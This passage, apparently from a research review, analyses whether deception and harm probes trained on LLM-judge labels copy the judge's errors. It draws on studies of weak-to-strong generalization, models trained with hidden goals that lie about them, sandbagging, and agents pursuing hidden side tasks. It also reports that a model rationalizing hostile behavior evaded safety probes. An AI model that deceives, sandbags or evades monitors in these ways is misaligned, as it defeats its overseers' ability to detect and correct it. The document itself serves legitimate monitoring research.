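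The choice of test labels also affects comparisons between labeling methods. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether Qwen-3-8B had answered factual questions correctly. They compared training labels from three sources: word overlap with a reference answer, an automatic score for factual consistency, and a Gemini model acting as judge. Probes trained on the judge's labels had the highest AUROC. But although every probe was tested on the same labels, those labels took the judge's verdicts as ground truth. A probe trained on the judge's labels therefore had an advantage whenever it repeated the judge's mistakes.

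Srey and colleagues' human check suggests that much of the improvement was real. On 100 answers per dataset, the judge's labels matched a human's 94–98% of the time. Labels from ROUGE-L, the most comparable word-overlap measure, matched only 55% of the time on one set of science questions, so training on the judge's labels should clearly help there. On another dataset, the two rates were 97% and 95%, and 100 answers are too few to distinguish them. A higher AUROC on that dataset could reflect better labels or just patterns in how the judge labels answers. Srey and colleagues recommend reading their scores as agreement with the chosen labeling method.

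Labeling the test set with a second judge can reveal mistakes that only the first judge makes, but not mistakes that both make. Srey and colleagues did this in an experiment on longer texts, using test labels from GPT-5.4 Mini after Gemini had labeled every claim in a human-checked sample about books as true. Because the kind of text also changed, a lower score in that experiment would not show that the first judge's errors were responsible.

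### When corrected labels barely change the result

Correcting the labels barely changed the results in a study by Subhnil and colleagues. Their labels came from an automatic answer grader, not a language-model judge, and the grader made systematic mistakes, such as marking "true" as wrong when the reference answer was "yes". They counted a miss whenever their probe gave a failed attempt at least a 50% chance of being correct. Among attempts that the larger model could almost never turn into a correct answer, even by starting over, correcting the labels lowered the miss rate from 0.797 to 0.779. No other figure they reported changed more, and the AUROC for predicting a correct answer rose by at most 0.004.

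The miss rate on the corrected labels does not establish that the probe inherited few errors, because the probe learned from the uncorrected ones. If the researchers changed only the labels used for scoring, the probe kept any errors it had inherited, and comparing the old and new miss rates shows how much faulty test labels had distorted the old one.

The fall in the miss rate is still informative. If the correction mainly removed correct answers from the group of failures, the rate could fall only if the probe had classified those answers as correct more often than the rest of the group. If so, the probe was usually right about these answers and seems not to have copied the grader's errors. But it also classified nearly four-fifths of the genuine failures as correct, so this is weak evidence that it had learned to correct the grader's mistakes. Retraining the probe on the corrected labels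 and comparing individual verdicts would settle the question.

### A test with two judges

A decisive experiment would use at least two judges that make different, known mistakes. Each judge labels the same training transcripts, which also get gold labels from people or verified facts. The researchers train one probe on each set of labels, keeping everything else the same. They score the probes on new gold-labeled transcripts, looking separately at the cases that only judge A got wrong and those that only judge B got wrong. The table gives hypothetical error rates that would point to inheritance.

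| Source of training labels | Cases only judge A got wrong | Cases only judge B got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 25% |
| Judge B | 25% | 70% |
| Gold labels | 20% | 20% |

Each probe fails mainly on the cases its own judge got wrong. If difficulty alone explained the probes' errors, the three rows would look alike, because a hard case stays hard whichever labels the probe learned from. The difference between 70% and 20% is the net effect of training on judge A's labels, measured on the cases judge A got wrong. Some of that effect might come from wrong labels making a probe worse in general. To measure this, we could train another probe on gold labels, flipping as many at random in each class as judge A got wrong.

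The effective sample size is the number of judge errors, not the total number of test cases. A judge with 90% accuracy makes about 100 errors in 1,000 gold-labeled cases. If the probe repeats half of them, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 4,000 gold labels. With 1,000 labels, a difference as large as the one in the table would be clear, but a difference of 5 points would not.

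Shared errors reduce the useful sample. If each judge makes 100 errors and they have 60 in common, only 40 of each judge's errors are distinctive, and the interval widens to about 15 points. That much overlap is plausible, since the five judges that Hopkins and colleagues compared rarely disagreed with the majority on games. Researchers could deliberately make the errors differ, for instance by instructing one judge to treat all role-play as honest. The useful sample also shrinks if the errors are mostly of one type, as they may be. The GPT-5 mini judge that Fujikawa and Sato tested almost never accepted a wrong answer, so even with their nearly 2,000 gold labels, researchers would learn almost nothing about the misses a probe might inherit from it.

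When two judges disagree about a binary label, exactly one of them is wrong, so people can find the errors that only one judge makes by checking just the disagreements. This misses the cases that both judges get wrong, which a transcript monitor is also most likely to get wrong. Training doesn't need many gold labels either, since Srey and colleagues found only modest gains beyond 128–256 examples. But a 90% accurate judge makes only about 26 errors in 256 labels, which may be too few for a probe to learn a pattern that it would pick up from thousands.

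Mallen and colleagues came closest to this design. Each of their 12 datasets had correct labels and a set of plausible wrong ones produced by a fixed rule, such as treating any sentence with a negation word as a contradiction. They trained models to give the wrong answers when the prompt named a character called Bob. On hard questions with Bob in the prompt, final-layer probes trained on Bob's labels had an average AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, while probes trained on correct labels for the same kind of prompts averaged about 0.86. For subtraction, the probes trained on Bob's labels reached 0.37, which is worse than chance. Changing only the labels can therefore determine whether a probe tracks the truth. However, because these models were trained to output Bob's answers, their final layer had to represent his errors. There is no comparable reason to expect a monitored model to represent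 a judge's mistakes so clearly.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a related comparison for language models trained on preferences between pairs of answers. On a benchmark designed to mislead judges, the judge's verdicts were almost random. A small model trained on those verdicts scored 46.3% on a gold-labeled test, compared with 82.5% for one trained on gold labels. The test had only 80 cases and the judge was unusually bad, so the result is weak evidence of how labels from a 90% accurate judge would affect a probe.

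As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run the crossed test on a probe for deception or harm. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) has part of the necessary data for a different task, predicting whether a model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. GPT-4o mini labeled the training data for one of the probed models, and people labeled the 1,000-sample test set, agreeing with GPT-4o mini on 90.9–94.8% of samples, depending on the dataset. Scoring the probes only on the samples where people disagreed with GPT-4o mini would show how often the probes repeat its errors. Retraining the probes on human labels would then show how many of those errors they inherited.

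## Which labeling errors a probe copies and which it corrects

Without a crossed test on deception or harm, the best evidence about how wrong labels affect a probe comes from statistics and experiments on other classifiers. Both suggest that a probe averages out random errors but learns errors that follow a pattern it can represent.

### Random errors leave the ranking alone

Suppose first that the judge's errors are random. It flags an honest transcript with probability $a$ and misses a deceptive one with probability $b$, whatever else the transcript contains. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a transcript with activations $x$ is truly deceptive. The judge can flag it in two ways: the transcript is honest and the judge makes a mistake, or the transcript is deceptive and the judge catches it. Adding the two probabilities gives

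$$P(\text{judge flags}\mid x) = a\,(1-\eta(x)) + (1-b)\,\eta(x) = a + (1-a-b)\,\eta(x).$$

With enough data, cross-entropy training makes the probe's score approach the probability that the language model labels $x$ positive, instead of $\eta(x)$. If $a+b$ is below 1, the score still rises with $\eta(x)$, so the probe ranks transcripts in the same order as a probe trained on gold labels. Only the threshold changes, from 0.5 to $(1+a-b)/2$.

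A judge that flags 16 of 800 honest transcripts and 145 of 200 deceptive ones has a false-positive rate $a$ of 2% and a miss rate $b$ of 27.5%. A probe trained on its labels gives a score of 0.37 to a transcript that is equally likely to be deceptive or honest. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe therefore misses transcripts whose true probability of deception is between 50% and 68%. Lowering the threshold to 0.37 recovers them. If $a+b$ were 1, the judge would flag both classes at the same rate and its labels would be useless.

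This result is well established. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues (2015) with first showing that labels corrupted in this way have the same best classifier as clean labels, if the aim is to maximize AUROC or to minimize the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate. The measured AUROC does fall. If a share $\pi$ of the transcripts that the judge flags are truly deceptive, and a share $\pi'$ of those it passes, then

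$$\text{AUROC against the judge} = \tfrac12 + (\pi-\pi')\left(\text{true AUROC}-\tfrac12\right).$$

In the example, $\pi$ is 0.90 and $\pi'$ is 0.07, so a perfect detector scores only 0.918. But random errors in a large test set shrink every detector's score by the same rule, so the best detector still ranks first.

The derivation also assumes ample data. A linear probe with several thousand weights can usually fit any labeling of 1,000 transcripts exactly, including the 71 wrong labels here, unless the developer penalizes large weights. Memorizing random errors makes a probe less accurate on new transcripts, but there is no reason to expect it to mislabel the same ones as the judge.

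The probe must also be able to produce the right curve of scores. With this judge, the correct scores level off at 0.02 and 0.725, whereas a logistic probe's sigmoid runs from 0 to 1. A logistic probe that is perfectly suited to gold labels may therefore fit the judge's labels slightly wrongly, which can make its ranking worse. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that an algorithm called Isotron, which learns the shape of the curve along with the weights, still finds the correct ranking given enough data. The paper also proves that the ranking stays correct under many kinds of error whose rate varies from transcript to transcript. The ranking can go wrong when the judge is much less likely to flag one kind of deception than another.

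### The same number of errors, with a pattern

In a variant of this example with the same totals, 150 of the 200 deceptive transcripts contain blatant lies and 50 mislead by omission. The judge flags 16 of the 800 honest transcripts, 140 of the blatant lies and 5 of the omissions. It still makes 71 mistakes, and $a$ and $b$ haven't changed.

A probe that can tell the three groups apart learns to score honest transcripts near 0.02, blatant lies near 0.93 and omissions near 0.10. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses all 50 omissions, including the five that the judge caught. At a threshold of 0.05, it catches all 50 with no false positives. The probe's true AUROC is 1 even though it misses a quarter of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold of 0.5, because every deceptive transcript scores above every honest one.

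A probe may be able to separate deceptive transcripts from honest ones but not the two kinds of deception from each other. If the judge labeled 72.5% of 200 deceptive transcripts as deceptive, this probe gives them all a score of 0.725 and flags all 200. It corrects the judge's errors because it couldn't learn the judge's exception for one kind of deception.

The less accurate probe would score higher on a test set labeled by the judge. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe that copies the exception matches the judge's labels on 96.9% of transcripts, and the probe that corrects it matches them on 92.9%. Their AUROCs against those labels are 0.941 and 0.918. But the first probe is correct on 95% of transcripts, and the second is correct on all of them. Unlike random errors, patterned errors in the test labels can reverse the ranking of two probes.

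The lower threshold works only if the judge flags omissions more often than honest transcripts. If the judge never flagged an omission, omissions would score below honest transcripts, and a threshold low enough to catch them would flag everything. The lower threshold can also produce many false positives when the judge's false alarms are concentrated in one kind of honest transcript. If all 16 fall on 80 honest transcripts that discuss fiction, and the probe can recognize these, all 80 score 0.20, above the omissions. Catching the omissions then means flagging all 80, a false positive rate of 10%, although the AUROC would still be 0.975.

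### Capacity and the amount of data

Simple probes are not necessarily safer. A simple probe corrects the judge only if it groups the mislabeled cases with cases that have the same true label, and only if the judge labeled most of that group correctly. If the probe can't distinguish omissions from honest transcripts among the 850 cases, it misses every omission, because the judge flagged only 21 of them as deceptive. Training on gold labels wouldn't change this, since only 50 of the 850 cases are deceptive. The misses therefore result from the probe's inability to detect omissions rather than from the judge's errors.

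If the flagging rates stay the same but omissions make up more than about 52% of the deceptive transcripts, the judge labels most deceptive transcripts honest. A probe that can't distinguish omissions from blatant lies then scores all deceptive transcripts below 0.5, so it also misses the blatant lies, most of which the judge had caught.

Even a linear probe is flexible enough to copy the judge in this example. If one feature of the activations equals 1 in every deceptive transcript and another equals 1 only in blatant lies, training on the judge's labels gives the first feature a weight of about 1.7 and the second a weight of about 4.8. The probe then detects mainly blatancy, because the judge responded mainly to blatancy.

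If the second feature is faint, how much the probe uses it depends on the amount of training data. Suppose the feature has a value of only 0.25 in blatant lies, so the probe needs a large weight to use it, and the developer adds a standard penalty of half the squared weight to the total loss. The calculation applies this penalty only to the second feature's weight, because it hardly affects the first's. The table gives the scores that minimize the penalized loss as the training set grows and its mix of examples stays the same.

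| Training transcripts | Score for blatant lies | Score for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

With little data, the penalty outweighs the gain from fitting the exception, so the probe flags omissions, but with 10,000 transcripts it misses them. Had the judge's errors been random, more data would have moved the scores of all deceptive transcripts closer to 0.725. The effect depends on a fixed penalty, because if the developer raised the penalty in proportion to the amount of data, the scores would be the same at every size. Still, developers who add judge-labeled data have a reason to track accuracy on a few gold labels and to stop when it falls, even if agreement with the judge is still rising.

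### Students that outperform their supervisors

Researchers have studied the hopeful case, in which a model outperforms its labeler, under the name weak-to-strong generalization. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much smaller GPT-2. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

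A student scores 0 if it only matches its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 as the student typically recovered about half of the gap between these two levels of performance. Adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Students recovered much less of the gap when they learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

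A probe can recover part of the performance gap while still copying its supervisor's systematic errors. In the 1,000-transcript example, the judge labels 92.9% of cases correctly, the probe that copies the judge's exception for omissions scores 95%, and a gold-trained probe scores 100%. The copying probe misses every omission, but its PGR is 0.30 because it corrects the judge's 16 false alarms and 10 missed blatant lies. Adding a term that rewards confidence might not help, since it could push a score of 0.10 toward 0 as easily as a score of 0.725 toward 1.

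The OpenAI researchers also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test cases on which the student gives the same answer as its supervisor. A student that always agrees can't improve on the supervisor, and they found that students improved more where they disagreed more. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let $J$ be the supervisor's label, $s$ the student's score and $g$ the truth. Under the conditions below,

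$$\mathbb{E}(s-g)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(J-g)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-J)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. The last term is the misfit, the student's remaining disagreement with the labels it learned from. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least that amount.

The proof is geometric. Least-squares training finds the function closest to the supervisor's labels among those the student can compute. Suppose the truth is one of these functions, and suppose they form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Then the lines from the student's function to the truth and to the supervisor's labels meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows as in Pythagoras' theorem. For a linear probe without a sigmoid, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the inequality becomes an equality.

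The example illustrates the theorem and its limits. The judge gets 71 of its 1,000 labels wrong, so its mean squared error is 0.071. The table gives the results for three probes trained by least squares.

| What the probe can tell apart | Score for omissions | Misfit with the judge | Error against the truth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| Only deceptive from honest | 0.725 | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
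| Only blatant lies from the rest | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.079 |

For the first two probes, misfit and error add up to the judge's error, as the theorem requires, so the probe that disagrees more with the judge has less error. The third probe can't represent the truth, and part of its disagreement with the judge comes from that limitation. Even with gold labels, its error would be 0.047. Its misfit is nearly the same as the first probe's, so a developer who measured only disagreement couldn't tell a probe that copies the judge's exception from one that can't detect omissions.

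Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with additional error terms, for finite data and for students that can represent the truth only approximately. In simulations and on tasks such as predicting the solubility of molecules, the gain closely matched the misfit. When they swapped the weak and strong models in simulations, the misfit instead matched the student's loss of accuracy. A probe's judge may well be the stronger model, so when a probe on a small open model disagrees with a GPT-5 judge, the probe may be correcting the judge or may be less accurate than it.

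The theorem requires squared loss, while most probes use cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to classification, but not to an ordinary logistic probe. Averaging the outputs of two logistic probes doesn't generally give another logistic probe, so the set of logistic probes is not convex. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ probes, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. They also reverse the usual loss, measuring how far the supervisor's probabilities are from the student's instead of the other way around. With a judge's yes-or-no labels, the reversed loss would be infinite for any probe that gave a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so a developer would need probabilities from the judge.

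Mulgund and Pabbaraju's experiments used GPT-2 as the supervisor and larger GPT-2 models as students. They set $k$ to 100 and froze the students' internal weights, which makes the students close to probes. On four text datasets, larger students disagreed more with the supervisor and had lower loss on true labels. The misfit exceeded the gain throughout, which they attribute mainly to the students being unable to fully represent the truth. They also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain if the student can represent the supervisor's labeling exactly, because training then reproduces the supervisor, including its mistakes.

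### Choosing a judge by what the probe inherits

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) separate copied errors from corrected ones exactly for linear students trained with squared loss, a setting that includes linear classifiers on a frozen model's activations. They split the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. In the simplest case, the student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second, so its total error is the inherited part plus the error that would remain with perfect labels.

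The most accurate judge therefore may not train the best probe. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in a direction the student can represent. A judge with many scattered mistakes may be a better labeler than one with fewer mistakes that all concern omissions.

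A developer can't tell from unlabeled transcripts which judge is better in this sense. Li and Cai describe two cases in which every observable quantity is identical, but training on a given supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. In at least one of these cases, any method without gold labels will be right about whether training helps no more than half the time. The number of gold labels needed to choose among supervisors depends on how many differences between the trained students remain unresolved, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. It does not grow with the number of dimensions in the activations, which is in the thousands. A developer with five candidate judges could therefore realistically use gold labels to choose among them. These results are only a guide for a logistic probe, since they assume squared loss and training settings that don't depend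 on the labels.

The similarity between the judge and the monitored model may also affect how many labeling errors a probe copies. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes labels that depend partly on misleading features that accompany the right answer in some data but not in others. In its mathematical model, the student picks up fewer of these features from the teacher when the two represent them less similarly. If this carries over to probes, a judge from a different model family than the monitored model would pass on fewer of its own errors.

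The OpenAI experiments may understate how readily a strong model copies its labeler's errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* warns that its strong models may never have learned the features needed to imitate a weak model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior clearly. Those models could then copy human labelers more easily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2.

### Classifiers trained on language-model labels

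Experiments on text classifiers show how much the pattern of errors matters. In *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to sort sentences into nine types of relationship, such as cause and effect. They compared labels from Llama-3-70b, which was right on 47.5% of the test set, with artificial labels that were right half the time.

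When the artificial errors were spread evenly over the other eight classes, BERT reached 65.1% accuracy on correct test labels. When they all went to a similar class, it reached only 41.0%. With errors that depended on the features of each sentence, it reached 59.8%, and with Llama's labels 51.6%. The first two figures differ because spreading the errors evenly keeps any one wrong label rare. If half the labels in a class are wrong, each of the eight wrong classes gets only about 6% of the labels, and the correct label is still by far the most common. If all the errors go to one class, that wrong label is as common as the correct one.

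Llama's errors fell between these extremes, and BERT corrected few of them. With labels from five language models prompted without examples, BERT's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the labeler's to 7.6 points above it. The models also tended to confuse the same classes, so a second language model might share the first one's mistakes. These experiments used one dataset and fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, so the effect sizes may not carry over to probes. A two-class probe has less room to correct errors, since labels that are right half the time on each class would carry no information about the correct class.

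A second study seems to give a more reassuring result. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, trained classifiers on GPT-4's labels for 14 social science tasks, such as finding political speeches that discuss immigration. To test the effect of noisy labels, they had GPT-4 label each text three times with some randomness in its output, then dropped the texts on which its answers varied, about 250 of the 1,250 training texts per task. The remaining labels were markedly more accurate, but BERT's F1 fell by an average of 0.004. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that belong in the category, and recall, the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags.

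The average change was small, but individual tasks ranged from a loss of 0.066 to a gain of 0.036, and the smaller training set may have canceled some of the benefit of cleaner labels. More importantly, the filter removes only labels on which GPT-4 was inconsistent, so consistent mistakes remain, as they do with Fujikawa and Sato's repeated judging. Both of the classifiers that Pangakis and Wolken compared could have learned these mistakes equally well, so the small difference between them doesn't show whether they did.

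Other results in the same study suggest that the classifiers copied GPT-4's tendency to flag too many texts. GPT-4 had a median precision of 0.51 and recall of 0.80. BERT trained on GPT-4's labels had 0.50 and 0.74, whereas BERT trained on as many human labels had 0.71 and 0.54. When the task was to find references to political groups in headlines and posts, precision was 0.30 for GPT-4, 0.21 for BERT trained on its labels, and 0.71 for BERT trained on human labels. These similarities don't prove that GPT-4 and BERT were wrong about the same texts, which would require comparing their answers case by case. Pangakis and Wolken nevertheless warn that training a classifier on GPT-4's labels will not remove GPT-4's biases and may magnify them.

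Some of these biases were easy to recognize. At first, GPT-4 tended to label a speech as being about immigration just because it mentioned a foreign country. The researchers found such errors by reading the cases where GPT-4 and people disagreed, and rewrote the instructions before creating the training labels.

Dropping inconsistent labels, by contrast, could even make the probe copy the judge's errors more closely. Suppose the judge in the 1,000-transcript example has a 10% chance of flagging an omission each time it reads one. After three readings, about 73% of the omissions have three "honest" labels, 0.1% have three "deceptive" labels, and the filter drops the rest. The judge's flagging rate on the remaining omissions is about 0.14%, down from 10%. The filter makes the labels look cleaner by removing nearly all the evidence that would have let a lower threshold recover the omissions.

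## Whether activations let a probe see what the judge missed

A judge reads only the transcript, while a probe reads the monitored model's activations. If the activations record a belief that contradicts what the model wrote, a probe might detect a lie that the judge labeled honest. Premise 3 would then fail even for a systematic error, because the probe would be using information the judge didn't have.

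### The case for hidden information

A probe might detect lies that the judge missed if a deceptive model's activations represent the belief or intention that its text conceals. The judge can't observe this state, but its labels correlate with it because the judge catches the clumsier lies. Training the probe to separate the two labels may therefore teach it to detect the state, and it may then also detect the state behind lies that the judge would miss.

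*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the easiest case for detecting deception from activations, in which the model has an internal feature that activates whenever it deceives, either as a cause of the deception or as a by-product. Some harmful models may not have such a feature. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that a model that rationalized its hostile behavior evaded probes because its activations lacked the internal conflict that the probes relied on.

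The best evidence that such states exist comes from *Telling FIBS* by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained two models to have different hidden goals. Both models then denied having the first model's goal, so the first was lying and the second was honest. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a monitor reading them had no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. A probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on data like its training set, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Because the two sets came from different models, some unrelated difference between the models could have shifted the scores. In a related test, probes distinguished transcripts containing a model's true hidden goal from transcripts containing other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997, which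 makes that explanation less likely.

The training data for this probe contained almost no lies of that kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 transcripts, mostly "contextual falsehoods", in which the model contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation. In a typical example, they took an answer that an existing dataset had marked as truthful or deceptive, then added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no reply. Anyone can label these exchanges from the text. The probe still generalized to lies that no reader could identify, which is the last step of the hopeful argument.

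But it did so from labels that were nearly all correct. Most labels were determined by how the researchers built the examples, and language-model judges then filtered the data. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated the remaining label noise at 0.74% by comparing the labels with the verdicts of another language model, Claude Fable 5. That estimate would miss any mistakes Fable 5 shares with the labels, but this is still far from the situation in premise 2.

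Two other results show that a model can be more accurate than the labels it learns from. In an image experiment from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, researchers trained linear probes on the activations of stronger vision models, using 40,000 labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier. The probes recovered about half of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and that of probes trained on true labels. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024) proves that, for linear models with suitable features and plentiful labels, a student can reach high accuracy from labels that are almost random, even when it could fit those labels perfectly. So a probe that is able to copy the labeler's errors won't necessarily do so. But in both results the labeler errs because its own features are poor, whereas a judge fooled by a well-written lie errs because of something in the text,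 which the probe also has access to.

### The text is in the activations as well

A token's vector depends on the token and everything before it, so the activations contain much of what the judge read. Let $T$ be the transcript, $H$ the concealed state and $J$ the judge's label. If the judge sees only the transcript, then

$$P(J=1 \mid T, H) = P(J=1 \mid T).$$

Among transcripts with the same text, the judge is equally likely to flag the honest ones and the deceptive ones. If a probe could extract from the activations everything the judge used, also using the concealed state $H$ would not help it predict the judge's label, and the training loss would favor ignoring $H$. The concealed state helps predict the label only where the probe recovers the judge's cues imperfectly.

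The equation does not hold if the judge receives information from outside the transcript. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-5 the available facts about how each case arose. Labels made this way can correlate with $H$ even among transcripts that read alike.

A hypothetical example shows how good the probe's reading has to be before it copies the judge. Suppose half of the transcripts are deceptive, and the judge flags 80% of these and 10% of the honest ones. The activations show perfectly clearly whether the model is deceiving. They also contain a cue, such as an evasive tone, that matches the judge's label with probability $r$, and mismatches occur at random. When a deceptive transcript lacks the cue, the best prediction $p$ of the judge's label satisfies

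$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.8}{0.2}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The first fraction comes from the deception and the second from the missing cue. A logistic probe can represent this rule exactly. The table gives its scores for the two kinds of transcript where the cue is misleading.

| How often the cue matches the judge's label | Deceptive, cue absent | Honest, cue present |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.14 |
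| 80% | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.92 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches the well-hidden lie only if $r$ is below 0.8, the rate at which deception itself predicts the judge's label. If $r$ is above about 0.86, the probe also ranks the hidden lie below an honest transcript that contains the cue. Both errors can occur even when the activations encode the deception perfectly clearly, because the probe is trained to predict the judge's labels.

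Real probes may resemble the top or the bottom of the table, depending on how well they detect the kinds of cue that judges use. The evidence suggests that they detect words, tone and format very well.

### What remains when the telltale text is gone

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested linear probes on three behaviors: sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. In ordinary tests, the system prompt or the model's written reasoning often reveals the behavior, for instance through an instruction to underperform. People who evaluate transcript monitors routinely filter out such passages, and the researchers did the same for probes. The probes' AUROC then fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

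Filtering out the telltale tokens may leave traces of them in later vectors, so the researchers also trained models to show the behavior without ever describing it. On these models, the probes' AUROC for sandbagging was 0.51, barely above chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered test. For bias, it was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

These results show that the probes had learned to use mostly the text, and they hold whether or not the training labels were right. The activations may still have held other information, since training does little to make a probe use it when the text already gives the answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that earlier probes had also been ineffective on models with hidden goals. Their own probe succeeded with far more varied data and a more flexible design, a small transformer that combines information across many layers and tokens.

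Probes that detect malicious requests can depend on individual words. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The probe then did far worse than chance, ranking nearly all harmless requests above the malicious ones. The removal must have changed the two classes differently, and the figure probably exaggerates how much the probe depends on vocabulary. Tests on harmless and malicious requests that share a vocabulary revealed further weaknesses. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* describes a similar shortcut in probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. These probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

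A probe can also outperform a monitor because the agent's prompt contains text that the monitor was not given. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that, in some runs, had instructions to complete a hidden side task. In one set of environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor given only the agent's actions. But the monitors were not given the agent's system prompt, which the agent's activations can reflect. If the prompt contained the side-task instruction, the probe had a cue that the monitors lacked. The design limits this advantage because steps before the agent began the side task counted as harmless, so a probe that detected only the instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

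### Probes that learned from correct labels

Two studies show how a probe can learn a shortcut that didn't come from a judge. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examines detectors that check whether a scenario breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The paper's own probe is a single direction, like Xiao and Aranguri's, computed as the difference between the average activations of compliant and violating examples. The labels came with the benchmark.

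The probe's mean AUROC was 0.952 with the correct rule in the input, 0.955 with no rule, and 0.955 with a rule from an unrelated field. A direction fitted to the sentiment of movie reviews reached 0.914 on the same task. The probe seems to have learned to detect whether a scenario sounded like a violation, which worked on this benchmark because scenarios that sounded bad usually were violations.

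To remove the shortcut, the researchers combined two rules with two scenarios in each of 200 templates, so that every rule and every scenario appeared once in a violation and once in a compliant case. A program computed the labels by comparing numbers. Word-based classifiers scored exactly 0.500, and the original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The best probe trained directly on these cases reached only 0.670. A language model that had to answer in one token scored 0.507, but the same model scored 0.849 when it could reason step by step, on a sample of 40 templates.

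A judge that reasons could therefore label many of these cases correctly, and a probe trained on its labels would still get them wrong, so those errors would not be inherited from the judge. In the models tested, the probe could pick up the alarming tone of a scenario but not the comparison between rule and scenario that determined the answer. These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters on the combined cases, and probes on larger models did somewhat better, so a much larger model might work out that comparison in its activations.

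In Kumar's tests of deception probes, a system prompt told Gemma 3, an open model from Google, either to answer honestly or to give a deliberately false answer. Every response to the second instruction was labeled deceptive, though 29–41% of them contained the correct answer. On the largest model, the probe separated these correct-answer responses from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for responses that left the correct answer out. It had learned to recognize that the model had been told to deceive, whether or not the model did so. Kumar points out that this could be useful for detecting intent, but the probe may just be recognizing the prompt.

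The style tests only partly support the second reading. Style instructions, such as to answer like a pirate, cut the average AUROC of the largest model's probe to 0.485, while a second probe trained on four of the eight styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. But the second probe used a different layer, where a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on those same four styles. Varied training data accounts for the improvement from 0.921 to 0.983, and much of the original drop depended on the choice of layer. The activations evidently contain a signal that persists when the style changes, but it is uncertain whether that signal represents an intention or the instruction that produced it.

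*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tries to keep the content of the answer away from the probe. Its training examples pair the same factual statement with an honest or a dishonest system prompt, and the researchers leave out the last five tokens of the response. For "The blue whale is the largest animal", the training data therefore excludes activations from the point where the statement becomes true or false. This removes the answer's content as a shortcut, but the system prompt remains one because it determines the label and affects every later activation vector.

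In these studies, the probe learned whatever best predicted its labels, such as a scenario's tone or the presence of an instruction. When the labels come from a judge, the best predictor is probably whatever in the text influenced the judge's decisions.

### What a judge's own activations contain

*Opening LLM Judges* also used probes on the judge's own activations, to test whether they contain the information needed for the right verdict even when the judge gives the wrong one. In one experiment, Mistral-Small-24B, an open language model, chose the better of two answers. Its verdicts agreed with human labels on 70.0% of 590 test items. A probe trained on the unchanged judge's activations with 3,349 human labels agreed on 75.3%.

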